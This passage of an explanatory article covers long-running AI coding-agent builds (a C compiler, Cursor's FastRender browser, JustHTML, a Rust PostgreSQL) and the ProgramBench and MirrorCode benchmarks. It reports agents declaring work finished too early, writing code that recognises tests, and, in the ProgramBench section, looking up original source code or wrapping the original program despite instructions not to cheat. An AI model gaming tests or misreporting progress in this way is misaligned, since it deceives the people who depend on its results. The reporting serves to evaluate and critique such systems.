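Carlini planned to let Claude keep improving the compiler over the following days, but the public repository seems to have stopped changing by mid-February. A reader linked to version 6f1b99 in *OK, so Anthropic's AI built a C compiler*, a discussion that beardyw (2026) started on February 13. AUR's *claudes-c-compiler* (2026), a volunteer-made package for Arch Linux, still had that version on March 28. By the start of March, Anthropic had also not accepted a small fix for "hello world" that figitaki proposed on February 6.

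Other people continued to work on copies of the compiler. Regehr published his copy with the 11 fixes and invited others to keep testing it. On March 1, an automated account belonging to Blitzy added changes to another copy, including fixes to the linker and complex-number arithmetic.

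## Cursor's web browser and the dispute over it

Carlini's 16 agents worked without a manager. Cursor wanted hundreds of agents to work on one program, and found that they interfered with one another's work without managers. The program was FastRender, a web browser that Lin, an engineer at Cursor, had started as a side project in November 2025.

A browser turns the code of a web page into the picture on the screen. It reads the HTML, which holds the content, and applies the CSS, which sets the appearance. Then it works out where everything goes and draws the page. It also runs JavaScript, which makes pages interactive. Lin told Willison that he chose a browser because the project is ambitious, browsers have detailed public specifications, and anyone can see how well one works.

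Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that he began with one agent, asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and repeatedly telling it to continue. It lost track of the work, got stuck on difficult details and often announced success far too early. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and with them the harness could produce a simple browser without JavaScript. A single agent would have taken too long to build a complete browser, so Lin looked for a way to get ten times the progress from ten times the computing power.

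### Designs that failed

Lin first gave all the agents equal status and one shared file, where they claimed tasks and reported their progress. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held it too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking it. Lin found that even when locking worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because most were waiting.

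He then tried optimistic concurrency control, which needs no locks. An agent can read the file at any time, but it can't save its edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Git handled competing claims by Carlini's agents in much the same way. This was more robust, but no agent took responsibility for the whole browser. The agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and long periods passed without progress.

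Carlini's agents also had equal status and used locks, but they made progress, probably because each lock covered only one task and his tests supplied plenty of separate problems to work on.

Next, Lin gave the agents different jobs. A planner set out the work, and an executor took responsibility for it and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents heading in the wrong direction could not change direction until the next round.

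Lin therefore dropped the planner and let the executor plan as it went. He also removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, do research, hand out tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the project was finished. It started pausing at random, stopping other agents, writing code itself and declaring the work complete too early. Lin concluded that he had given it too many jobs at once.

### Planners and workers

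In the design Lin kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It studies the current state of the project and creates tasks. If an area is large enough, the root planner starts a subplanner for it, which can start its own subplanners. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, without contact with other workers. It then sends the planner a report on the work done, problems and surprises, which the planner uses to decide what comes next.

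Lin showed Willison a run devoted to CSS. Some planners covered broad subjects, such as reading style sheets, while workers had jobs as narrow as fixing how one module handled namespaces. Lin said most commits caused no merge conflicts because the planners gave workers tasks with little overlap.

It is unclear whether a judge took part in the main browser run. In January Lin wrote that a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and Fortune also described planners, workers and judges. According to the February account, Lin removed the judge before arriving at the final design. He also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

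The planners still needed careful instructions. When Lin told them to generate many tasks, they produced only a few, but they attempted more when asked for 20 to 100. Agents told to implement the specifications put a lot of work into obscure features that few websites use. Agents also neglected speed until Lin explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits.

### A week with 2,000 agents

At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once. Cursor had split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own harness on a large machine running about 300 agents. This probably explains why some accounts mention hundreds of agents and others thousands.

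The stable system ran for about a week, made 10 million tool calls, and peaked at roughly 1,000 commits an hour. Willison put the project's total at nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all of them came from that week, the average would be only about 180 an hour.

The line counts vary more. Lin reported over 1 million lines in 1,000 files, while Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, claimed more than 3 million. Jordan Topoleski of Cursor later told R&D World that the agents had written about 1.3 million lines in six days. The counts may cover different versions of the code or include different amounts of copied library code.

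Lin's figure of trillions of tokens is plausible. After 46 hours, the CSS run had sent 12.9 billion tokens to the models and received 514 million back, with nine planners and 111 workers active. At the same rate per agent, 2,000 agents would use about 800 billion tokens in a week. Cursor had also run earlier versions, which would add to the total.

### Why Lin tolerated broken commits

At first Lin required every commit to be completely correct. If an agent renamed a function but missed one of the places that used it, the browser would no longer compile, and no other agent could commit until someone corrected the name. Many agents would try to fix the same small error and interfere with one another, as Carlini's agents had done with the Linux kernel.

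Lin then let agents commit code with small errors and trust other agents to fix them soon. He says the error rate stayed low and steady. But the shared code may fail to compile at any given moment. Lin suggested that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, a version that an agent regularly cleans up for release. When Cursor published FastRender, it did not point readers to a version known to work.

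### The dispute

Lin's January 14 post said that the agents had made meaningful progress on a browser. Truell made a stronger claim on X: "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." Hacker News users replying to pavlov quoted the rest of Truell's announcement and compared it with the published code. An opinion column, *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*, called the announcement untrue. The critics had four main objections, and the evidence for them differs.

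#### Whether the code compiled

Lin's post linked to the code and included a video of the browser. The published version did not compile, though the post had not said it would. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported 34 errors and 94 warnings. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly either, and recent changes had gone into the shared code despite failing the automatic checks.

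The failed checks alone are weak evidence about the code. One commenter counted 160,469 automatic runs, of which 247 had succeeded, and attributed the failures to a spending limit on the account, which would stop a check regardless of whether the code worked. Lin, who posts as wilsonzlin, replied that the failing check was not a standard one and that he had updated it.

The 100 broken commits are stronger evidence. They are hard to reconcile with Lin's statement to Willison that agents fixed such errors "after a few commits". They do not confirm embedding-shapes' suspicion that the browser had never compiled, because at their peak rate the agents could make 100 commits in six minutes.

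A programmer called CanadaHonk got the browser to run after two hours of fixing errors. Another commenter in the same discussion as pavlov said that some older versions compiled, including one from about an hour before the announcement.

Lin, again posting as wilsonzlin, explained that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had when the post appeared, but eventually produced working code. He merged a newer version to fix the problem. In embedding-shapes' own test, the code compiled again starting with a commit made early on January 16. The README in wilsonzlin's *FastRender* called the engine experimental and listed the tools needed to build it. On January 19, Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser window.

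#### Whether it was "from scratch"

Truell called the rendering engine, the part that turns code into a picture, "from-scratch". He said its features included HTML parsing, text shaping (choosing and positioning the letter forms) and a custom virtual machine for running JavaScript. But the project used existing libraries, including some from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started. pavlov described FastRender as just a non-functional wrapper for Servo.

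That description goes too far. A commenter replying to wilsonzlin had checked the libraries and found that Servo's code broke HTML into its basic pieces, matched CSS rules to parts of the page and supplied some low-level structures. A library called Taffy handled two of the layout methods, and the agents had written the rest of the layout engine and the browser's internal model of the page. But Willison found HarfBuzz, an existing library for text shaping. Truell's list was therefore wrong about text shaping and at least partly wrong about HTML parsing.

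The virtual machine did exist, but Lin said it was still under development in a copy of his own earlier JavaScript project. The browser also contained QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, which Lin said an agent had added as a stopgap while others worked on the custom engine. Another agent had switched JavaScript off, and it was still off when Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison.

Lin proposed a looser standard, under which a from-scratch browser may use any library that other major browsers use, such as HarfBuzz. He agreed that the agents should have written some of the other parts themselves, and he started removing the libraries used for those parts. He blamed his instructions, which had not specified which libraries were allowed. He listed the forbidden libraries for a later run and says this corrected the problem.

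Some critics also suspected the agents of copying code. One found a function in FastRender that was almost identical to one in Servo's styling code, but it only returned a stored setting, and two programmers could easily write the same thing independently. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, accepted that the agents had done more than connect libraries and had not copied an existing browser, but he criticized the project for a different reason.

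#### Whether it displayed real pages

Truell said that simple websites rendered "quickly and largely correctly". "Largely correctly" matches what Willison saw on the two sites he tried. Both were legible, but a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button, and a closing quotation mark appeared several times on his weblog. Lin later showed Willison pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but a little slow. CanadaHonk had reported that some pages took a full minute to load, so "quickly" was an overstatement.

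Browser engineers were more worried about the code behind the pictures. Terzian wrote in a reply to wilsonzlin that the loop for updating the page did not follow web standards. He called the browser "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine. He thought AI could help build one, but only if experts set the patterns and agents filled in the features.

The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla employee who helps standardize JavaScript. He was impressed that the browser worked at all and that agents could manage so much code, even poorly. But he considered it badly bloated, since Servo and another browser, Ladybird, each did much more with about a million lines of code.

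A browser can display a few pages even if its foundations could not support the rest of the web, so Willison's screenshots do not refute Terzian's criticism. Lin had run into a similar problem with the first simple browser, whose architecture could not be extended into a full one. He blamed the original specification. He also stressed that Cursor had built FastRender to study the agents and never meant it for everyday use.

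#### Whether a person stepped in

Truell said the system had run "uninterrupted for one week". Lin told Willison that once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it.

The critics looked for signs of human work in the repository's history. In the discussion with pavlov, embedding-shapes noted that the names and email addresses on commits changed around the time of the repairs, and concluded that someone had patched the code by hand. More than 3,700 commits carried the name "root", but two carried "Ubuntu", a common default when a person logs in to a rented Amazon machine. Another commenter found that Cursor's agent had helped with at least one repair. The names reflect how someone set up a machine and don't prove that a person wrote the code, since an agent can also commit from a machine that a person uses.

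One reader asked Lin whether an agent or a person had fixed the errors. Lin replied publicly that the errors were resolved and that he had merged newer code, but he did not say who had fixed them. Even if he fixed them himself, the week-long run could still have been uninterrupted, because the repairs came afterwards. The claim of an uninterrupted run does not cover all the work, though. Lin wrote that this run made "the vast majority" of the commits, so some came from elsewhere, and he changed the instructions between runs when he saw poor results.

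### A smaller browser from one of the critics

embedding-shapes released the one-agent browser on January 27 in response to the excitement over FastRender. It used no third-party Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to handle images and text. The Mac version was only a one-megabyte download. Willison found the code fairly readable.

In the discussion of *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, embedding-shapes described a simple set-up of a requirements file for the project, a file of general instructions reused from other projects, and Codex running GPT-5.2. The repository also contained web specifications and many browser tests, but embedding-shapes said the agent apparently never opened them.

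In a discussion with Imustaskforhelp, Willison said that the smaller browser was the more impressive result and disproved his earlier belief that only a team of parallel agents could make real progress on a browser. It shows that a basic page renderer can be built without a team of agents or a million lines of code. But a skilled programmer guided the agent for three days, and Cursor was attempting much more, including JavaScript. Both projects used GPT-5.2, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the gap in quality.

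### What Cursor did next

The browser was one of several large projects in Lin's January post. An agent had also made video rendering in an upcoming Cursor product 25 times faster by rewriting it, and the company had merged that code for release. Three more builds were still running: a copy of Excel, a Windows 7 emulator and a Java language server, which gives code editors suggestions and error messages (Lin).

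In a later run, agents also split FastRender into many packages. It had been one large program, and hundreds of agents compiling it at once had overloaded the machines' disks. The code was badly broken after the split, but the agents got it working within a few days. The run progressed several times as fast because agents spent less time waiting for the compiler.

Cursor let some users try part of the harness from February 5 and released long-running agents as a research preview a week later.

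In July, Cursor compared the old harness with a redesigned one by having agents in each write a Rust version of the database SQLite from its 835-page manual, Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the versions built with the new harness answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and those built with the old one answered 11% to 77%. Every version built with the new harness eventually reached 100%.

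The old swarm wasted much of its work. In two hours with the model Grok 4.5, its agents made 68,000 commits, while those in the new swarm made about a thousand. The old swarm also hit more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. In all, 1,173 agents had worked on the same file, and the program contained three separate packages for SQL, a database query language. A high commit count, like the one reported for the browser, can therefore mean that agents are repeating or undoing one another's work.

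Cursor made several changes to prevent this. Planners now record design decisions in shared documents, so that two of them don't build the same thing in different ways. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. Workers can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system blocks new commits to it until another agent splits it up. Agents also keep a short guide of useful discoveries, which every new agent receives at the start.

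With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. If the old harness had inflated FastRender to the same degree, a few hundred thousand lines would have been enough, which supports Medhurst's complaint about bloat. Lin himself now wrote that the browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

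Using a cheaper model to write the code also reduced costs. The SQLite build cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything and $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5 wrote the code. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reported that teams of agents had by then moved from Cursor's research into its main product, and that SpaceX had bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion. In September, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced a feature in which one coordinating agent can work on an application for months and delegate tasks to thousands of subagents.

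## Tests, specifications and reference programs

Cursor had its agents rebuild SQLite from the manual alone and kept the tests back for grading. In most other large builds, the agents had tests from the start, and some programmers chose a project because it had them. Stenström (2025), in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, recommends picking a project that already has many tests, because an agent working alone needs a way to measure its progress.

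After each change, an unattended agent has to find out what is still wrong and whether the change helped. This is easy with compilers, browsers and databases, because people have spent decades writing standards and detailed tests to make rival products behave alike. Long builds therefore tend to target this kind of software.

### Where the feedback comes from

| Source | What it can reveal | How it divides the work | What it misses |
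|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Missing features and departures from the standard | By chapter or feature | The agent's own misreadings, and mistakes in the text |
| Conformance suite | Exact inputs that give wrong results, and regressions | One failing test or test file per agent | Anything that nobody wrote a test for |
| Reference program | The expected output for any input | By input, or by swapping in one new part at a time | Bugs in the reference program, and inputs nobody tries |
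| Real programs used as test inputs | Failures in combinations of features that people actually use | One program per agent | The location of the fault, and errors that don't affect the result |
| AI judge | Faults that have no exact test, such as an ugly page or confusing code | By the aspect under review | Whatever the model overlooks |

A specification can be enough if it is good and the model is strong. *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* describes trials in which models had to implement zstd, a file compression format. It reports that GPT-6 Astra passed every test more than 99% of the time, for about $1 per attempt. Later trials used harder targets, including the standard for IMAP, which mail programs use to read messages on a server. But a specification can't be run, so the agent can't use it to check results automatically. The contradictory keyword in Huntley's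 CURSED went unnoticed for a month.

Running a conformance suite checks only a fixed set of cases, but a reference program can supply the expected output for new ones. Wang and Jung's *Rustlantis* describes randomized differential testing, which feeds the same program to different compilers, or to one compiler with different settings, and compares the results. Carlini applied the same principle using GCC and also located the faulty file this way. In the benchmarks ProgramBench and MirrorCode, agents are asked to rebuild whole programs, so there is also an original to compare with.

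Real programs often expose problems that small tests miss, but when a kernel fails to start, it is hard to tell why. Agents also can't divide the work once they all run into the same bug, as Carlini's agents did with Linux. An AI judge can examine things that no test measures, but it can miss faults. Codex looked at screenshots of Willison's game and did not notice the black spheres on the raccoons.

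### JustHTML and its port

An HTML parser reads the text of a web page and turns it into a tree of headings, paragraphs and other elements. The hard part is handling mistakes such as `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes the bold text before the paragraph inside it and then closes italics that never began. The HTML5 standard specifies how to repair such errors so that all browsers do it the same way. The public html5lib-tests collection contains thousands of these cases with the correct results, and can test parsers written in any programming language.

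Stenström built JustHTML, a parser written in Python, in his spare time over a couple of months. He told the agent to keep working without asking questions, but he reviewed the code and made all the commits himself. The first version passed less than 1% of the tests. Small fixes and reorganization brought this to about 30%, and after a long period of work it passed them all.

Stenström then found that his parser was three times slower than html5lib, an existing Python parser with a reputation for being slow. An agent rewrote one stage in Rust, a language he doesn't know, which barely closed the gap. Around this time he discovered html5ever, a fast and accurate Rust parser from the Servo project, and almost gave up on his own. Instead he threw away the code and started again, passing under 1% of the tests, with agents consulting html5ever's source. The second parser also reached 100% but was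 still slower than html5lib.

The tests gave the agents no reason to write fast code, so Stenström set up a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, and a collection of 100,000 popular web pages. Only Gemini 3 Pro made progress with these, and it eventually made the parser faster than html5lib.

Stenström also found that the tests never ran large parts of the code. Since he considered the suite complete, he told the agent to delete those parts. The code that builds the tree shrank from 786 lines to 453 and became faster. Deleting untested code is risky because it may handle rare but real cases that the tests miss. Stenström worried about this and had an agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates random broken pages. It crashed the parser several times. After repairs, the parser processed 3 million pages without crashing. However, the fuzzer could detect only crashes, not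 errors such as a paragraph in the wrong place. Running the same pages through html5ever and comparing the trees could have revealed such errors.

In December 2025, Willison had Codex translate the Python parser JustHTML into JavaScript. He gave it the Python code and the tests, had it write a plan, and added an early milestone of parsing one simple page. Then he told it to do the rest and went out. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) counts eight prompts over about four hours, including a "Keep going" after his account hit a usage limit. The agent produced 9,000 lines of JavaScript, and the tokens would have cost $29.41 at full prices. Codex's final summary listed 8,892 passing tests and 13 skipped tests, and the skipped tests all involved pages with scripting.

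Willison concluded that if a problem can be reduced to a robust test suite, an agent in a loop will very probably solve it. But his agent also had a finished parser to translate, which Stenström's agents had needed months and two designs to produce. It also used a newer model than most of Stenström's work, so comparing the two projects doesn't show how much the reference code helped.

Other programmers soon made versions in OCaml, which Willison (2025) describes in *AoAH Day 15*, and in Swift. Kyle Howells, who made the Swift version, timed four parsers that had been built with the help of the same tests. According to *swift-justhtml* (2025), html5ever took 303 milliseconds, the JavaScript version 1,035, the Swift version 1,313 and JustHTML 4,189. Python is a slow language, which accounts for part of the difference, but the Swift version was also slower than the JavaScript one, although Swift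 usually runs faster.

### Four attempts at PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used database with about a million lines of C code and nearly 40 years of history. Its main regression suite runs about 46,000 queries and compares the results with stored ones. In April 2026 Michael Malis, who had once managed a PostgreSQL installation with over a petabyte of data, began using AI to rebuild PostgreSQL in Rust so that it would be easier to change.

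*pgrust*, a post on Malis's blog malisper.me, reports 250,000 lines of code after two weeks, with a third of the queries passing. He first had several agents build complete features separately, then spent two hours merging their work. It went better when each agent made a small change that got some more tests to pass, merged it and continued. With failing tests as the work list, he could run 17 agents before his computer reached its limit. A feature's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. Letting users attach comments to tables took an agent longer than most of the support for JSON, because it meant changing existing code.

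After about four weeks the agents' program passed 96% of the tests, but then progress nearly stopped because its structure could not support the last 4%. The remaining failures involved the planner, which chooses the best way to carry out a query. In an example from malisper.me's *Postgres in Rust*, PostgreSQL finds the names of users over 30 in one step that reads the table, drops the other users and keeps only the names, while the Rust version used three separate steps. There were dozens of such differences, and correcting even one meant changing code throughout the program.

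For the second attempt, a tool called c2rust translated the C code mechanically. Within days Malis and his partner Jason Seibel had 5.3 million lines of Rust that passed the whole suite, but passing did not show that this was the version Malis wanted. The code still worked like C and avoided most of Rust's safety checks, so it was no easier to change than the original. Rewriting a single function took hours, because every function that used it had to change too.

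The third attempt rewrote the translation in roughly a thousand pieces. The program could not run until all of them were finished, so Malis had no test results for most of the build and relied on agents that compared each new piece with the original. The pieces looked right and compiled, but when he tried to connect them, about 10,000 connections did not match because agents had translated the same type of data differently in different places. He had to start again after spending about $50,000.

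In the fourth attempt, the agents connected pieces early and checked specifically for mismatches in their reviews. This version passed the full suite in June. It cost about another $50,000 and ran about eight times slower than PostgreSQL. malisper.me's *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* adds that it also passed the isolation tests, which check what happens when several users work on the same data at once.

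*Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* checked the regression result and found it genuine. It compared 18 of pgrust's test files with PostgreSQL's originals, and all were identical. But pgrust's public test script ran the files one at a time, whereas PostgreSQL's own runs about 20 sessions at once. The pgrust script also turned off the command that forces data onto the disk. This is normal for regression tests, but it means the result does not show whether data would survive a power cut.

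According to the same article, translation succeeded where the first attempt stalled because it keeps the odd-looking checks that developers added to the old source code after past failures, even when no test covers them. The agents in the first attempt could also read that code, but they had built their own design around it.

#### Bugs in the original

Passing the suite did not guarantee that pgrust behaved like PostgreSQL everywhere. Malis next ran millions of inputs through the C and Rust versions of individual functions, and proved mathematically that the two versions of other functions were equivalent. In August he said he had covered about 15% of the database this way and found about 100 bugs in pgrust and 20 in PostgreSQL itself.

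One of the PostgreSQL bugs affects an index for points on a map. When a new point is added, the index checks whether that point lies above, below or level with a central point. The programmers had labelled any other outcome an "impossible case", but Malis (2026) showed in *BUG #19597* how to reach it.

The index treats two heights as level if they differ by at most 0.000001. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, and the next number they can store below 17,179,869,184 is about 0.0000019 smaller. Suppose the new point is at 17,179,869,184 and the central point is at the next number down. They are too far apart to count as level. To check whether the new point is above, the index adds 0.000001 to the central point's height, but the computer rounds the sum up to exactly 17,179,869,184, so the new point does not count as above. It is not below the central point either, so PostgreSQL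 rejects a valid point.

A faithful translation would make the same mistake, so comparing its output with PostgreSQL's would show no difference. This bug produces an error message, but one that returned a wrong answer in both versions without an error could go unnoticed. Tiwari (2026), in *Fix reachable "impossible case" in SP-GiST quad tree*, proposed a fix for PostgreSQL 14 and later that uses exact comparison when the other checks fail. *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* lists four more reports from the same work, including an overflow in money amounts and several memory errors.

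### What a pass rate proves

If a program fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs, the chance that it passes all *n* randomly drawn tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule of three puts the failure rate of a program that passes all of 770 tests below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. A program that failed on 1% of inputs would have about one chance in 2,300 of passing them all. For a program that passes all of 46,066 tests, the limit is 0.0065%, which would allow up to about 65 wrong answers a day in a database that handles a million queries a day.

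Even these limits rarely apply to the tests used during a build. The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter, but test writers deliberately collect difficult cases. Stenström found that lxml, one of the most popular Python parsers, passed only 1% of html5lib-tests, yet people use it on real pages all the time. An agent in a loop also keeps working until the tests pass, so it would end with a perfect score even if the program failed on many other inputs. Some agents even write code that recognises particular tests. The rule needs tests that had no influence on the program, such as hidden or newly generated ones.

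In his final check of Anthropic's compiler, Regehr ran about 200,000 random programs from YARPGen and found no more miscompilations. This puts the miscompilation rate below roughly 0.0015%, but only for the sort of program that YARPGen generates. Stenström's 3 million pages put the crash rate below one in a million, but they don't set a limit on other kinds of failure.

Security is harder to measure this way, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. A flaw that affects one input in a billion will almost never show up in a random test, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Mature software with a large test suite still has such flaws. In August 2026 the PostgreSQL Global Development Group announced a single update that fixed 28 security vulnerabilities and more than 110 other bugs in its database.

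Most tests check only whether the output is correct, so they don't catch slow code. JustHTML and pgrust both had perfect test scores while running slower than the programs they imitated, and both got faster only after their developers began measuring speed directly. *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* (malisper, 2026) reports that the next release of pgrust was ten times faster and beat PostgreSQL by 30% on benchmarks of ordinary transactions.

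Unusual conditions can matter as much as unusual inputs. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* recounts that in 2018 PostgreSQL's developers learned they had misunderstood for twenty years how Linux reports a failure to write to disk. A test that runs a query on a healthy disk would never reveal this mistake. In an interview for Postgres FM's *pgrust*, Malis discussed tools for such problems, including Antithesis, which tests software under simulated faults. In October he still called pgrust experimental, and in *pgrust v0.4-beta* (Malis, 2026) he advised users to keep standard PostgreSQL for any data they cannot risk losing.

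### Builds without a ready-made suite

When no test suite exists, the agents can write their own tests, but the same misunderstanding can get into both the code and the tests. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over $50, and the agent takes this to mean $50 or more. It writes code that gives free delivery at exactly $50 and a test that expects this, so the test passes. If an agent in a later session reads the instruction correctly and fixes the code, the test fails, and the agent may well mistake the fix for a regression and undo it.

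Assigning the tests to a second agent helps if the first one was careless. It helps less if the instruction is ambiguous, because two copies of a model are likely to interpret it the same way. Writing the tests before the code does not solve the problem either, and in the zstd trials it was one of the conditions that significantly impaired the models' performance.

Tests written by agents are still good at catching regressions, because they record what the program did before a change. Some checks work even when nobody knows the correct output. A fuzzer, for example, only has to detect crashes. A database should return the same rows whether or not it uses an index, and a document converted to another format and back should keep its text. Such checks can expose contradictions within the program, but they cannot show that it does what its users wanted.

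A person can supply that information by giving a few worked examples or trying the product, but this makes the build less autonomous. Better models have not removed the need for this help. *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* finds that the gap between what models can write and what they can check without much help has been growing, because each new model makes it possible to attempt something harder.

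## Benchmarks that ask agents to rebuild whole programs

Many developers publish only the build that worked, although Malis wrote about the PostgreSQL attempts he had to abandon. Developers also choose their own projects and can keep changing the tests and prompts until the agents succeed. Benchmark designers give up most of that freedom. They fix the tasks in advance, run several models under the same conditions, grade the results with hidden tests and publish the failures too. Carlini built his agents a better test when they got stuck on the Linux kernel, but nobody does this for an agent in the middle of a benchmark.

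Five recent benchmarks set tasks that take more than a single function or bug fix. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Benchmark | Size | What the agent starts with | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 200 tasks | A program it can run but not read, and the documentation | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | A program it can run but not read, the documentation and some of the tests | 7 days and 10 billion tokens on the current leaderboard |
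| Zero2Repo | 17 tasks | A requirements document and a description of the interface | 2 hours |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 tasks | A written specification | — |
| FrontierSWE | 17 tasks | A prepared environment | 20 hours |

### ProgramBench

A team from Meta, Stanford and Harvard released *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) in May 2026. It uses 200 open-source command-line programs. Half have fewer than about 8,600 lines of code, but the set also includes FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

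The agent gets the finished program and its documentation. It can run the program but cannot open the file to see how it works, and it has no source code or internet access. It may write the new version in any language. The agent has to experiment to learn how the original behaves. For example, when rebuilding jq, a tool for searching structured data, it might run the original on a record with a missing field, note the output and write code that gives the same result.

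A different agent, which could see the source code, wrote the hidden tests. It ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the results. It also measured which lines of code the tests reached and wrote more tests for the rest. The researchers then discarded any test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. On twelve projects whose developers had written thorough tests of the whole program, the generated tests reached an average of 62% of the code, compared with 66% for the developers' tests.

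A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test and the agent does not cheat. If the program passes at least 95% of the tests, the task is "almost resolved". None of the nine models in the first evaluation resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 3% of the tasks (six programs) almost resolved, followed by Opus 4.6 with 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 with 1.6%. The other six models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had no almost resolved tasks.

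About a week after the release, Vincent Chen of the data company Snorkel AI interviewed Yang and mentioned that a GPT model had just become the first to resolve a task.

Later scores are easy to misread, because a ProgramBench percentage can be the share of tasks resolved, the share almost resolved, or the average share of tests passed. AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026), a page that collects model scores, listed Claude Fable 5.1 first on September 1 with 87.6%, without naming the measure. The figure is probably the average share of tests passed, because if it were the share of tasks resolved, agents would have gone in four months from failing every task to perfectly rebuilding almost nine in ten programs in a set that includes FFmpeg.

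Anthropic's safeguards sometimes passed requests for the earlier Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, and outside testers could not easily tell when this happened. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* puts the rate of such substitutions on ProgramBench at 100%, so an early score reported for Claude Fable 5 may partly or wholly reflect the weaker model's work.

#### What agents did with internet access

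ProgramBench normally blocks the internet because all 200 programs have public source code. To see how much the block matters, the researchers repeated the test with internet access for four models, still telling them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run to check whether the agent had found the original source code online or submitted a thin wrapper that passed every command to the original program.

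A majority of the judges found cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of these cases the agent had looked up the source code. The rate for GPT 5 mini was 1%, but that model did very little work, averaging 15 calls per task in the main evaluation.

These rates are rough, since the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect cheating afterwards. But Snorkel AI (2026) refers to a later report from the ProgramBench team about agents that gamed the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

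#### Whether a perfect score is possible

The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, but the agent that has to pass them cannot. A test may therefore depend on something that the second agent has no reason to try. For example, the critique *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two commands that the documentation does not mention. An agent could pass these tests only by guessing that the commands exist or by remembering them from training.

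The ProgramBench team had checked for this and reported that no test used an undocumented command or option. The critique contradicts that report and names a specific program and specific commands. One such program would not make the other 199 impossible, but if such flaws were common, they would lower the share of tasks resolved while hardly affecting the average share of tests passed.

A weaker objection came from a commenter who noticed that one task listed 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, that the original program itself had failed. ProgramBench ignores these tests when grading, so they can't lower an agent's score, but they do suggest that automatic test writing produces many unusable tests. Another commenter asked how well people would do. This matters because a score of zero reveals little about AI if skilled programmers would also get zero.

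Vetto, another benchmark maker, released its own set of 50 tasks based on the same principle. Its *ProgramBench Vetted* lists extra checks for fairness, for duplicate tests and for opportunities to cheat.

### MirrorCode

The research group Epoch AI released MirrorCode in June 2026 with METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program but cannot see its source code or use the internet. MirrorCode's 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression.

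MirrorCode differs mainly in letting the agent see most of the tests and check its program against them at any time while it works. On average 34% of the tests stay hidden, because otherwise an agent could store the expected answer for each input in a table. The new program must reproduce the original's output exactly, including its error messages.

Submissions are scored on a separate machine that doesn't have the original program, so one that merely calls the original would fail. This is better protection than a panel of judges, because the cheat fails even if nobody notices it. In a trial, Epoch AI also told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

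Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* presents gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, as its main success. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer weeks. The page describes the task as solved, but a footnote says the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates, which hardly any users would notice. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so gotree remains unsolved by the benchmark's own rule.

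An agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that no model had solved any of the large tasks when the benchmark launched, so this run probably failed.

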